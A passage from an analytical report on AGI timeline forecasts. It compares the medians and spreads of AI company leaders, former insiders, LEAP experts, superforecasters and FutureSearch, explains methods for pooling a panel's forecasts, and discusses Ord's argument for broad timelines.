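| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The medians moved one to two years later. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved earlier by about the same amount in the first quarter of 2026.

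However, outside events can't account for all of the adjustment. Adding possible delays to a forecast can only make each percentile later, but Jurkovic's 90th percentile moved four years earlier. The final forecast probably gave some weight to the simpler time-horizon model, in which Jurkovic's interval ended in 2033. Lifland later explained the move from the model's December 2028 to 2030 as a precaution against unknown flaws in the model. It is also unclear how much the final figures allow for war or regulation, since the whole forecast begins by assuming that neither would interfere. The shift of one to two years is therefore better evidence of how far these forecasters adjusted their models overall than of how much delay they expected from politics or the economy.

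The chance of a long halt to AI development affects the median much more than the halt's length does. Suppose AGI has a median of four years and a σ of 0.9 if nothing interferes, but there is a 25% chance of an immediate halt. The overall median is 4.6 years if the halt would last two years, 5.7 years if it would last five, and 5.9 years if it would last forever, which is the result of the no-arrival formula for q = 25%. Once a halt is long enough to push nearly all the affected futures past the median, making it longer has almost no further effect.

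Some forecasters prefer to leave such events out. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the authors hadn't thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The project now forecasts when milestones would arrive if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

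Because the project's forecast assumes no political or economic interference, any interference can only make the true date later. A reader who wants the actual date has to allow for that. For example, someone who gives a 30% chance of a halt lasting decades should take roughly the 71st percentile of the project's forecast as the overall median. LEAP's question has no such condition, so its experts had to allow for regulation, war and recession themselves. Some of the gap between LEAP's dates and the project's may therefore reflect expected interference, even if the two groups agree about the technology.

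### Two ways to combine people

The simplest way to summarise a panel is to take the median of its members' medians. Another is to average their cumulative curves by taking, for each date, the mean of the members' probabilities that AGI will have arrived by then. This produces a pooled distribution with its own median.

The table compares the two methods for panels of three people, each with a lognormal forecast and a σ of 0.9. All figures are in years:

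| Individual medians | Median of medians | Median of the averaged curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 25 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 3, 8 and 25 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 3, 19 and 25 | 19 | 12.7 |

In the top row, the three people give chances of 63%, 50% and 2% that AGI will arrive within four years. The average is 38%, so the averaged curve takes almost two more years to reach 50%. The median of medians doesn't depend on how far away the third person's forecast is, and would still be four years if that person expected to wait 1,000 years. In the middle row, the early and late forecasts lie at similar ratios from the central one and nearly cancel out. In the bottom row, two people expect a long wait, and the other person's shorter forecast moves the averaged curve's median more than six years earlier.

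Averaging a panel's curves can delay the median, as it does when most members' forecasts cluster around early dates and a minority expects a much longer wait.

The median of medians shows what the middle panellist thinks, while the averaged curve shows what someone should believe if they trust each panellist equally and can't tell who is right. The averaged curve isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Murphy and colleagues note that averaging forecasts from well-calibrated people (those whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, for example) gives a forecast that is no longer well calibrated. It tends to be too wide. If each panellist has a different piece of good evidence, someone with all of it could be more confident than any panellist, but the average is less confident than a typical panellist.

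### What a different method changed in the AI Impacts survey

The large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts shows how the choice of method affects real results. The original analysts averaged the respondents' probability curves. Adamczewski found that most alternatives failed on this data. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities, for example, would push every percentile almost infinitely far into the future because of a few enormous answers.

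Another candidate was the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It gives extreme opinions more weight than the ordinary average does. If one person gives 10% and another 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 3.2%. If the second person gives 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to about 1%. But many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can reduce the geometric mean to zero.

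The remaining option was the median, so Adamczewski took the middle respondent's probability at each date instead of the mean. Taking the middle year at each probability gives the same curve, because the middle respondent's probability reaches, say, 50% on the date by which half the respondents have reached 50%.

The reanalysis also merged the survey's questions about tasks and occupations, which the original analysts had kept apart:

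| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the questions accounts for most of the headline median's move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski kept the questions separate, the choice between mean and median made very little difference to the median year but a large difference to the width of the forecast. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the averaged curves, even though it includes the much more pessimistic answers about occupations.

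An averaged curve rises slowly at the end because a minority of respondents gives very low probabilities even for distant dates. If 20% of a panel expects something never to happen, the average can't rise above 80%, however sure the others are. The median ignores such a minority, but it can produce misplaced confidence. Many respondents thought full automation of occupations by 2100 was nearly impossible, and many others thought it nearly certain. With opinion split like that, the median curve can climb steeply when the majority moves from one side to the other, even though hardly anyone's probability has changed. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

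The reanalysis shows the middle half of respondents around the combined curve to keep the disagreement visible. For 2048, where the combined forecast is 20%, their answers run from 1% to 60%. The original charts instead showed a 95% confidence interval for the average curve, which is narrow because an average of thousands of responses is precise. Readers can easily mistake that narrow interval for near agreement among the researchers.

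### Uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

LEAP provides an estimate of how much of a panel's width comes from each person's uncertainty and how much from differences between people. On many questions, experts gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's answers, averaged these distributions and split the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the result:

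total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

Across all such questions in the first three surveys, 49% of the variation was uncertainty within individuals and 51% was disagreement between them. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, uncertainty within individuals accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2030, it accounted for 41%. These figures depend partly on the tails of each person's distribution, which the researchers had to extrapolate from the three quartiles.

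None of those questions was about when AGI will arrive, and the split for AGI could be quite different. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to forecasts of the US economy. Among AI specialists from industry and think tanks, individuals' own uncertainty made up 85% of the variation for economic growth in 2030 and 68% for growth in 2050. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, it made up 38%, compared with 74% among superforecasters. Disagreement therefore seems to matter more for distant dates, and more among AI specialists than among superforecasters.

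If an even split held for the logarithm of the waiting time to AGI, a pooled distribution would have a σ about 1.4 times that of a typical panellist. The panel of three with medians of 3, 4 and 25 years has almost exactly this split.

That panel also shows why a panel's averaged curve is a poor match for one insider's forecast. Suppose an insider agrees in every respect with the panel's middle member:

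| | Insider | Averaged curve of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Median | 4.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 90th percentile | 12.7 years | 41 years |

The two forecasts seem to agree about the near term and then diverge, as they would if they came from two individuals, one less certain than the other. A lognormal with the panel's 10th percentile and median would have a σ of about 1.2, but all four people have a σ of 0.9. The panel's curve is wider only because one member expects AGI much later, so the extra width reflects disagreement about progress rather than greater individual uncertainty.

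A fairer comparison uses the median of the panellists' answers at each percentile, because this reflects how uncertain a typical member is. LEAP usually reports its results this way, and presumably did so for its AGI quartiles. Pooling the panellists' distributions instead can give a substantially wider range. For work hours in 2030, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while those of the pooled distribution were 7.3% and 34.6%.

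The other option is to pool insiders' forecasts as well, so that both curves include disagreement. LEAP has too few insiders to represent them well, since only 20 of the 339 experts in its first three surveys worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Combining the forecasts of a few outspoken company leaders would be no better, because forecasts of early AGI are more likely to make headlines.

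## How much of the gap between generalists and insiders is spread

If generalists give later medians than insiders only because they are less certain, the two groups should roughly agree about the next few years and diverge after that. If generalists expect slower progress, their lower percentiles should be later too. Few forecasters publish enough percentiles to tell these patterns apart. The comparisons below are this report's own calculations from published figures.

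### Splitting a gap between two medians

The median wait is e × r, where e is the wait until an early percentile, such as the 10th, and r is the ratio of the median wait to e. A larger r means the early half of the distribution has a larger log spread.

Suppose an insider has a 10th percentile of two years and a median of four, while a generalist has a 10th percentile of three years and a median of 12. The ratio of median to 10th percentile is 2 for the insider and 4 for the generalist. Giving the insider the generalist's ratio, with the 10th percentile still at two years, moves the median from four years to eight. Those four added years are the spread effect. Raising the 10th percentile from two years to three then moves the median from eight years to 12. This second increase is the shift effect, which lengthens every wait by the same factor.

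The split between shift and spread depends on which change is made first. If the 10th percentile moves to three years first, with the insider's ratio unchanged, the median is six years, and switching to the generalist's ratio then adds six more. Spread therefore accounts for either four or six of the eight years. Working in logarithms would remove the ambiguity, since ln(median) = ln(e) + ln(r), but it would divide up the ratio of the two medians, not the gap in years.

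Either effect can be negative. If the forecaster with the later median has the smaller ratio, their narrower distribution reduces the gap, so the shift effect is larger than the whole gap.

The method needs an accurate early percentile, because if e is too low, r will be too high, and vice versa. Rounding a true 10th percentile of 18 months to one year overstates r by 50%. A six-month error hardly matters when the early percentile is 13 years away.

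### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose inputs went into Cotra's model, had 169 participants. According to Hadshar, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They forecast in teams for four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

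One question asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview standard, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. This is a lower bar than most definitions of AGI. The question asked for a 90% interval, so the early percentile here is the 5th:

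| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (32–34 answers) | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 | 0.61 |
| Experts (23–24 answers) | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 | 0.72 |

The superforecasters were more certain than the experts by the measure that matters for the median, which is the ratio of the 95th percentile's distance from 2022 to the 5th percentile's. That ratio was 7.5 for the superforecasters and 10.7 for the experts, even though the superforecasters' interval was wider in years (85 against 68).

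Measured in years from the forecast, the experts' median is 3.4 times their 5th percentile, and the superforecasters' median is 2.9 times theirs. Giving the experts the superforecasters' ratio would move the experts' median about 3.5 years earlier, to 2042. Then moving the experts' 5th percentile from 2029 to the superforecasters' 2035 would add 17.5 years. If the 5th percentile is moved first, that adds 20.6 years, and the lower ratio then removes 6.6. In either order, the later 5th percentile adds more than the whole 14-year gap, and the superforecasters' narrower spread reduces the gap.

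This result would hold even if the superforecasters' 5th percentile were off by a year or two. For spread to account for even half of the gap, measured as a ratio, that percentile would have to be about 2031 instead of 2035.

A second question gives weaker support. It asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by certain dates that AGI exists:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
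|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Interpolating with lognormal curves puts the medians at about 2071 and 2053. On these curves, the superforecasters' distribution is slightly wider than the experts' in the early half, and spread explains two or three of the 18 years between the medians. That estimate depends heavily on the first column. If the superforecasters had answered 2% for 2030 instead of 1%, spread would explain seven to ten years. People find it hard to distinguish such small probabilities, and no more than 15 experts answered, so the question about dates is better evidence.

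The teams' written explanations also point to different expectations about progress. One team attributed its disagreement mainly to whether forecasters extended very recent trends or took a longer view. Those who took the longer view noted that people had been overly optimistic in predicting AI progress for about 75 years. Members of several teams thought AGI would need a breakthrough beyond deep learning. These are reasons to expect a longer wait. The explanations show greater uncertainty too. For example, one team conceded that most of its members might be drastically underestimating near-future advances, but that would justify putting more probability on early dates.

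Between November 2022 and February 2023, a follow-up survey asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, counting only cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or AI that changed the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave 13% and experts 25%. Superforecasters had earlier put the chance of Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 above 13%. The definitions differ, and the follow-up had no incentives or teamwork. Each group's probability therefore depends heavily on the question, although experts gave about twice the superforecasters' probability in both cases.

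These experts were not mostly insiders, and only nine of those who gave dates were specialists in the field. Those nine had the same 5th percentile and median as the experts overall, so their gap with the generalists splits the same way. The tournament is therefore better evidence about the gap between generalists and specialists than about the gap between generalists and AI companies. Its result is consistent with the experiment on Cotra's model, where the superforecasters' slower expected progress moved the median by decades without any widening of the distribution.

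### Three forecasts of a superhuman coder

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* come closer to a controlled comparison, because three parties forecast the same event at the same time using the same model. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic follow AI closely, but neither worked at a company building frontier AI. Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR. FutureSearch's professional forecasters are nearer to generalists, and their colleague Dan Schwarz describes their view as fairly close to similar crowd forecasts.

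After allowing for factors outside the model, Jurkovic's median for a superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Their 10th percentiles were 2026, 2026 and 2027. The medians span five years and the 10th percentiles only one, which is what one would expect if the forecasters disagreed mostly about spread.

But Lifland and Jurkovic give only the calendar year for the early dates. A date of "2026" could mean January, nine months after the April 2025 forecast, or December, 20 months after it. For waits this short, that difference is enough to reverse the result.

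Some unrounded dates are available for the model's own output, before the adjustments for outside factors. Lifland's 10th percentile was December 2025 and his median was December 2028. FutureSearch's 10th percentile was in 2026 and its median was January 2032. If FutureSearch's 10th percentile was in January, spread explains about 2.5 of the three years between the medians. If it was in December, spread reduces the gap by one to two years, and the shift is larger than the whole gap. The published years are too imprecise to show how much of the gap is spread.

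The estimates for the individual stages can, because they are in months. The stages are the seven gaps between mastering a benchmark of research tasks and becoming a superhuman coder. The last two columns divide the 90th percentile by the 10th:

| Gap | Lifland's median | FutureSearch's median | Lifland's width | FutureSearch's width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 12.7 | 72 | 28 |
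| Large codebases | 3 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
| No tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 | 56 | 34 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Company-specific skills | 1.7 | 2.4 | 12 | 9.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 | 48 | 8 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 | 30 | 29 |

FutureSearch's interval is narrower, as a ratio, for every gap, though only barely for two. Yet its medians add up to about 75 months at the 2024 pace of progress, against 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. If greater uncertainty were the main reason for FutureSearch's later date, its intervals should be wider.

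We can also roughly split the total by assuming that the gaps are perfectly correlated. The 10th percentile of the total is then the sum of the individual 10th percentiles, which is 6.3 months for Lifland and 13.5 for FutureSearch. On this assumption, the shift effect contributes about +40 to +49 months to the 32-month difference between their median totals, and the spread effect contributes about −8 to −16. These figures are approximate because the model's correlation between gaps was 0.7. The seven-month difference between the 10th percentiles can easily disappear when forecasters report only the year, which explains why the published early dates looked so similar.

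Spread over the whole interval differs somewhat from spread in its early half, which can be measured by the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. FutureSearch's ratio is higher than Lifland's on four of the seven gaps, though only barely on one of them, and lower on the other three. Over the total, the ratio is 5.5 for FutureSearch and 6.7 for Lifland.

### Why FutureSearch expected longer gaps

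FutureSearch disagreed most with the other two forecasters about working without tests or detailed instructions. It expected this to take 18.3 months, while their estimates averaged 4.5. Schwarz explains that developers train AI using human ratings, models that imitate those ratings, or automatic checks such as unit tests. If a project takes a person six months, it is hard to see how researchers could produce the training data, or check the results, much faster than that. FutureSearch also noted that AI agents working on the benchmark consulted the benchmark's scoring function about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Agents that depend on such frequent scoring may do much worse without it.

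Lifland accepted part of this argument. He wrote that progress on tasks that are easy to check had repeatedly surprised him, while its effects on real work had been smaller than he expected. But he thought an AI able to complete huge coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback, which would leave little of the problem.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would steadily learn to handle codebases with more lines of code, much as it would learn to handle longer tasks. FutureSearch thought large code changes were a different kind of problem and might need a new training method, with artificial examples that would take time to create. On cost and speed, it expected the price of a given level of performance to fall about tenfold a year. Epoch AI had measured a median fall of about fiftyfold a year, but FutureSearch didn't expect that to last. Its main candidate for an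 unforeseen difficulty was teamwork, since agents working together have to decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and combine the results.

One of these reasons started as doubt about extrapolating from small code changes to large ones. FutureSearch doubted the extrapolation because it saw specific obstacles, which also made a quick success less likely. So it moved the 10th percentile from 0.5 months to 2.4 and the 90th from 18 to 34. If it had only doubted the method, it could have kept Lifland's median of three months and widened the interval around it.

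FutureSearch was slower on only some parts of the forecast. Its median for reaching month-long projects was 12.7 months, earlier than either of the other two, and it adopted the same interval as Lifland for when AI would master the benchmark.

Wider uncertainty explains part of why Lifland's forecast was later than Jurkovic's. Jurkovic's 80% interval for mastering the benchmark ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. If both are treated as lognormals measured from April 2025, their medians are about nine and 19 months. The 10th percentiles are only a month apart, so spread accounts for roughly six to eight of the ten months between the medians. Spread doesn't explain why FutureSearch's forecast was later than Lifland's.

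FutureSearch's overall forecast combined the estimates of only three forecasters, and its forecast for the gaps combined those of only two. Several of Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates share the same reasoning, so they are not fully independent.

### Widening a lab leader's forecast

Amodei's early 2025 remarks are the best-known insider forecast precise enough for this kind of test. In a statement Anthropic published after the Paris AI summit that February, he wrote that AI would resemble a country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". A month earlier, according to Windows Central, he had said it might take longer than 2027 but not "a whole bunch longer".

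Neither remark gives a median. One plausible reading is a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2030. A lognormal through those points has a σ of 0.43 and a 10th percentile in October 2026. Now keep that 10th percentile and widen σ to 1.1, about the width of Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts. The median moves to the end of 2031, four years later. Other readings give different answers:

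| Assumed median | "Almost certainly" means | σ | Median after widening to σ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 95% | 0.69 | Spring 2028 |
| End of 2027 | 90% | 0.56 | End of 2030 |
| End of 2027 | 95% | 0.43 | End of 2031 |
| End of 2028 | 95% | 0.25 | 2036 |

The change is largest in the last row, because that forecast starts out narrowest and has the latest 10th percentile. In the other rows, the change is one to four years.

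That is a large change to a three-year wait, but it still leaves the median far earlier than the generalists' dates. Moving Amodei's median to 2056, roughly the overall median of LEAP's experts in 2026, while keeping the 10th percentile in October 2026 would require a σ of about 2.3. Such a forecast would give a 10% chance of waiting about 600 years or more. No generalist has published a forecast that is that wide and also gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years.

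### Later statements by insiders

In February 2026 Amodei gave a probability for a longer period, saying he was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He reserved about 5% for disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories or turmoil inside several AI companies. Another 5% was for doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He expected success in one or two years for end-to-end coding, where results are easier to check.

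This 90% is compatible with a fairly wide distribution. If Amodei's median was 2.5 years away, a 90th percentile of ten years implies a σ of about 1.1, the same as Kokotajlo's. A median of two years would imply about 1.3, and a median of three years about 0.9. Under any of these assumptions, an insider can be about as uncertain as Kokotajlo or Ord and still expect AGI within a few years, so spread can explain little of why generalists' medians are decades later.

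A lognormal may be the wrong shape, however, because its tail thins steadily, while Amodei described a small chance of specific long delays. He also called the ten-year forecast the weaker of two claims he could make. The rest of his distribution could therefore still be narrow. According to a transcript on the newsletter A Letter a Day, he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might easily take a few years but that he could hardly see it taking longer. In that case, most of the probability would lie close to the median, with up to 10% in a separate lump far beyond it. Like a chance that AGI never arrives, such a lump has little effect on the median.

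The same transcript includes one of the few medians from an insider. The moderator recalled that a year earlier Demis Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Hassabis's early percentiles are unknown. But if his σ was as low as 0.5 and the decade ends in 2030, widening it to 1.1 while keeping the 10th percentile fixed would move the median to about 2038. If his σ was already 1.1, the median would stay the same.

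### Chances of rapid progress by 2030

Near-term probabilities provide a simpler test, because forecasters who differ only in spread should give similar ones. In the 2025–26 survey by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters gave an average 12.6% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave 14.0% and the public 18.1%.

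Amodei's 2025 remarks implied at least a 90% chance of the country of geniuses by the end of 2030. Widening that forecast to σ = 1.1 moves the median to the end of 2031 but still leaves a 45% chance by the end of 2030. Lowering that chance to the superforecasters' 12.6% while keeping the 10th percentile in October 2026 would take a σ of more than 9, which would put the median about a quarter of a million years away. The groups already disagree about the early part of the distribution, and greater uncertainty about later dates can't explain that.

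The events aren't identical, because the rapid scenario includes robots that can work in almost any home or factory and Amodei's definition doesn't require them. Respondents also chose the best match among three scenarios, so some futures with very advanced software but weak robots could count as "moderate". Some of the gap between 45% and 12.6% must come from these differences.

LEAP's first survey used similar scenarios, and Murphy and colleagues compared its results with lab leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel's votes to go to "rapid", which may overstate the probability they gave that scenario. titotal gives the example of someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance but expects some panellists to choose "rapid" even if progress is slow. That person should predict a vote share of about 35%. At least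 one superforecaster admitted to answering with a probability instead, so the 23% probably mixes both kinds of answer. Either way, most experts didn't share the leaders' near-term expectations.

The leaders may not be typical of people at AI companies. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between industry professionals and other experts, few of them statistically significant. In the newer survey, by Karger and colleagues, AI specialists gave a 62% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, close to the superforecasters' 55%. About half of those specialists worked in industry, and the researchers had sampled them at random from each company's research and engineering staff.

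But the final sample included only 27 industry professionals, and those willing to spend about eight hours on a survey may differ from their colleagues. Combining them with policy specialists could also hide a difference. Even so, the results suggest that much of the apparent gap between generalists and insiders is a gap between generalists and a few prominent insiders.

### Software tasks and the years after them

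Superforecasters don't always predict later dates than experts. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The public's median was 2037.

The three groups almost agreed about the rest of 2026. They expected the longest tasks that AI could do with 80% success to take people between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, so all three groups probably expected too little progress.

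The superforecasters' date for eight-hour software tasks falls within the one to two years that Amodei had given for end-to-end coding, although end-to-end coding is a harder test. But Amodei thought AI would match a country of geniuses within a few years, while the superforecasters' median for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, 19 years after their date for the software tasks. The experts' gap between the same two milestones was 20 years.

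Generalists can be fairly optimistic about software and still expect AGI late, because they expect a long wait between the two. These medians don't show whether they expect a long wait because they think progress will be slow or because they are unsure what remains to be done. FutureSearch's estimates favour the first explanation. Like the generalists, it forecast relatively fast progress on the length of coding tasks and slow progress on most of the later steps, and its early percentiles for most of those steps were also later. But FutureSearch was forecasting a superhuman coder, and the steps from there to AGI could be different.

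### Kokotajlo against the LEAP experts

Kokotajlo, a former insider, publishes a full distribution, so his forecast can be compared directly with LEAP's. In January 2026 he gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly everything by January 2029, and his median was December 2030. LEAP's experts, after allowing for the chance of no arrival this century, gave a 28% chance by about 2043 and a 50% chance by about 2056.

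Kokotajlo's median was five years away, 1.6 times as far off as his 28% date. The experts' median was 30 years away, 1.8 times as far off as their 28% date. The experts' forecast is slightly wider, but spread accounts for only half a year to three years of the 25-year gap between the medians. The shift effect accounts for the other 22 years or more.

The institute's summary doesn't give the LEAP experts' 10th percentile, so this comparison uses the 28% point and covers only part of the early half of each distribution. The definitions also differ. Kokotajlo's milestone requires greater ability, but LEAP's experts also had to allow for the time it would take a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists. Kokotajlo is also only one person, and someone who left an AI company to warn about AGI may not represent those who stayed.

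LEAP's superforecasters would be a better comparison, but without their quartiles, even their overall median of around 2053 is an estimate. If the gap between them and Kokotajlo is measured as a ratio, spread would account for half of it only if they gave AGI a 28% chance by about mid-2033, a decade earlier than the experts do.

Even less data is available for current insiders. A proper test would need 10th, 25th and 50th percentile forecasts from a large sample of staff at frontier companies and from a panel of generalists, collected on the same day with the same definition of AGI. The answers would have to include months, because rounding to whole years can hide most of the difference between two early percentiles. Researchers would also need each person's answers, since group medians can't show whether the people with the widest distributions are the ones who expect AGI latest.

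## Whether wide distributions are justified, and how they change

Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts are about equally wide (σ ≈ 1.1), although their medians are eight years apart. In March 2026 Ord argued that nearly everyone should be about this uncertain. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, which gives some evidence on whether Ord's advice was sound.

### The case for broad timelines

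Ord's main argument in *Broad Timelines* is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident about when AGI will arrive. Someone who puts nearly all their probability on a few years has to assume that everyone giving other dates is almost certainly wrong. Yet when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time. The disagreement also spans several fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all the evidence.

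Ord adds that many of these people are very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo is known for early dates but has an 80% interval of about 25 years. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours drew illustrative curves that each take at least 50 years to climb from 10% to 90%, and Dwarkesh Patel reproduced them as a fair picture of his own uncertainty. Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a reader to average the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. But if the forecasters have already widened their own curves to allow for one another's views, averaging them counts the same disagreement twice.

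Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038, a 10th percentile three years away, and about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. These figures fit together well, since a lognormal distribution with that median and 10th percentile gives a 21% chance within five years.

In an interview in July 2026, Ord kept the same median and gave several reasons why AGI could be more than a decade away:

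- AI keeps mastering one benchmark after another, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains after the current benchmarks, or ten.
- Even if time horizons keep growing on trend, nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AGI.
- Computing power for AI grew quickly partly because companies spent more and redirected existing chip production, and neither can continue indefinitely.
- The largest recent gains were in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt. An AI learning to run a profitable café has no such check, and might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.
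- AGI may need new concepts as well as larger versions of current systems.

We don't know how many abilities AI still needs to reach AGI, and it could be only one, which is a reason for a wide distribution. Limits on chip production and on checkable tasks are reasons to expect delay. Ord's median therefore reflects his views about progress as well as his uncertainty.

Ord also expects even a superintelligent AI to start out like a brilliant new graduate, without the experience that senior jobs require. Gaining that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This extra stage matters most for definitions of AGI that cover every occupation. Yet he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, or even that a company already had it in secret, though he thought this unlikely.

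### Humility in both directions

A common objection to such arguments is that humility is a reason to doubt late forecasts as well as early ones. In an online debate about AGI forecasts, one commenter argued that a distant median amounts to near certainty that AGI isn't coming soon, just as an early median amounts to high confidence that it isn't coming late.

A late median implies confidence that AGI won't arrive soon only if the distribution is fairly narrow. With a median 30 years away and a σ of 1, the chance of AGI within two years is 0.3%. With a σ of 2, it is 9%. Ord's forecast gives a 10% chance within three years, so the objection that late medians are overconfident about the near term mostly doesn't apply to it. The objection is stronger against someone who cites uncertainty as a reason to expect AGI decades from now but gives almost no chance to the next few years.

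Another commenter pointed out that there is no neutral way to spread probability over an unlimited future. Suppose one person spreads it evenly over the next 100 years. Their median is 50 years away, and they give AGI a 2% chance of arriving within two years. Another person spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 years, so that 1 to 10 years is as likely as 10 to 100. Their median is ten years away, and they give AGI a 15% chance of arriving within two years. Both could say they have no idea when AGI will arrive, and only evidence about AI can favour one distribution over the other.

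Another objection in the same debate was that the appeal to humility would once have justified a hundred-year median for self-driving cars or AI-generated videos too. The reply was that those technologies already had partial versions and obvious next steps, while nothing resembled even a bee-level AGI. That reply is much weaker now that AI can complete software projects that take people a day.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to Ord's essay with roughly a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. When Greenblatt deferred to other experts, this distribution became slightly wider and its median slightly later, but the chance of very early arrival also rose.

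An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a forecaster with those two percentiles gives 70% weight to their own curve and 15% to each of two other people's curves, which have medians of 2 and 25 years and a σ of 1. The combined median moves only from 5 years to 5.3, while the chance of arrival within one year rises from 6% to 8%. Deference moves the median much later only if most of the people a forecaster defers to expect a much longer wait, or if those expecting it get most of the weight.

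Greenblatt usually publishes probabilities close to the ones he held before deferring to others, so that people don't defer to a view that already includes their own. His published forecast is therefore more useful for averaging, but somewhat narrower than his overall forecast.

### What a year without AGI does

Even if forecasters learn nothing else, the passing of time changes their distributions. They have to rule out dates that have passed without AGI, just as they rule out compute requirements that AI has already met.

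Suppose the 10th percentile is two years away and two years pass without AGI. The new median is the old 55th percentile, because half of the remaining 90% lies before it. For a lognormal, that is the old median multiplied by exp(0.126σ). At σ = 0.5, the median moves from 3.8 years after the original forecast to 4.0, about three months later. At σ = 1, it moves from 7.2 years to 8.2, about 12 months later. At σ = 1.5, it moves almost three years later.

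So the wide forecaster reacts more than the narrow one to the same two years without AGI, even though both gave a 10% chance of arrival in that time. The difference grows if the wait continues. The table shows how long each forecaster still expects to wait, as a median in years:

| Time passed without AGI | Narrow forecaster (σ = 0.5) | Wide forecaster (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
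| 5 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.6 |

The wide forecaster could say for a decade that AGI was six to eight years away without changing their mind about anything. This follows from having a wide distribution, though to an outsider it may look like a prediction that keeps failing. The shift is larger under Laplace's rule, where each year without AGI moves the median date two years later.

In practice, forecasters learn much more from what AI can do than from the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet. The AI Futures Project said, when asked how much a year of data should narrow a forecast, that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise. If AGI came to look closer, or about as far away as before, its forecasters would probably become slightly more confident. If AGI came to look further away, they might become less confident, because their uncertainty would cover more years in the late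 tail. They also project slower growth in computing power and research staff in later years, which stretches the tail further.

### How the *AI 2027* forecasters changed their dates

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have published their revisions since April 2025. The figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland are for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while FutureSearch's are for a superhuman coder:

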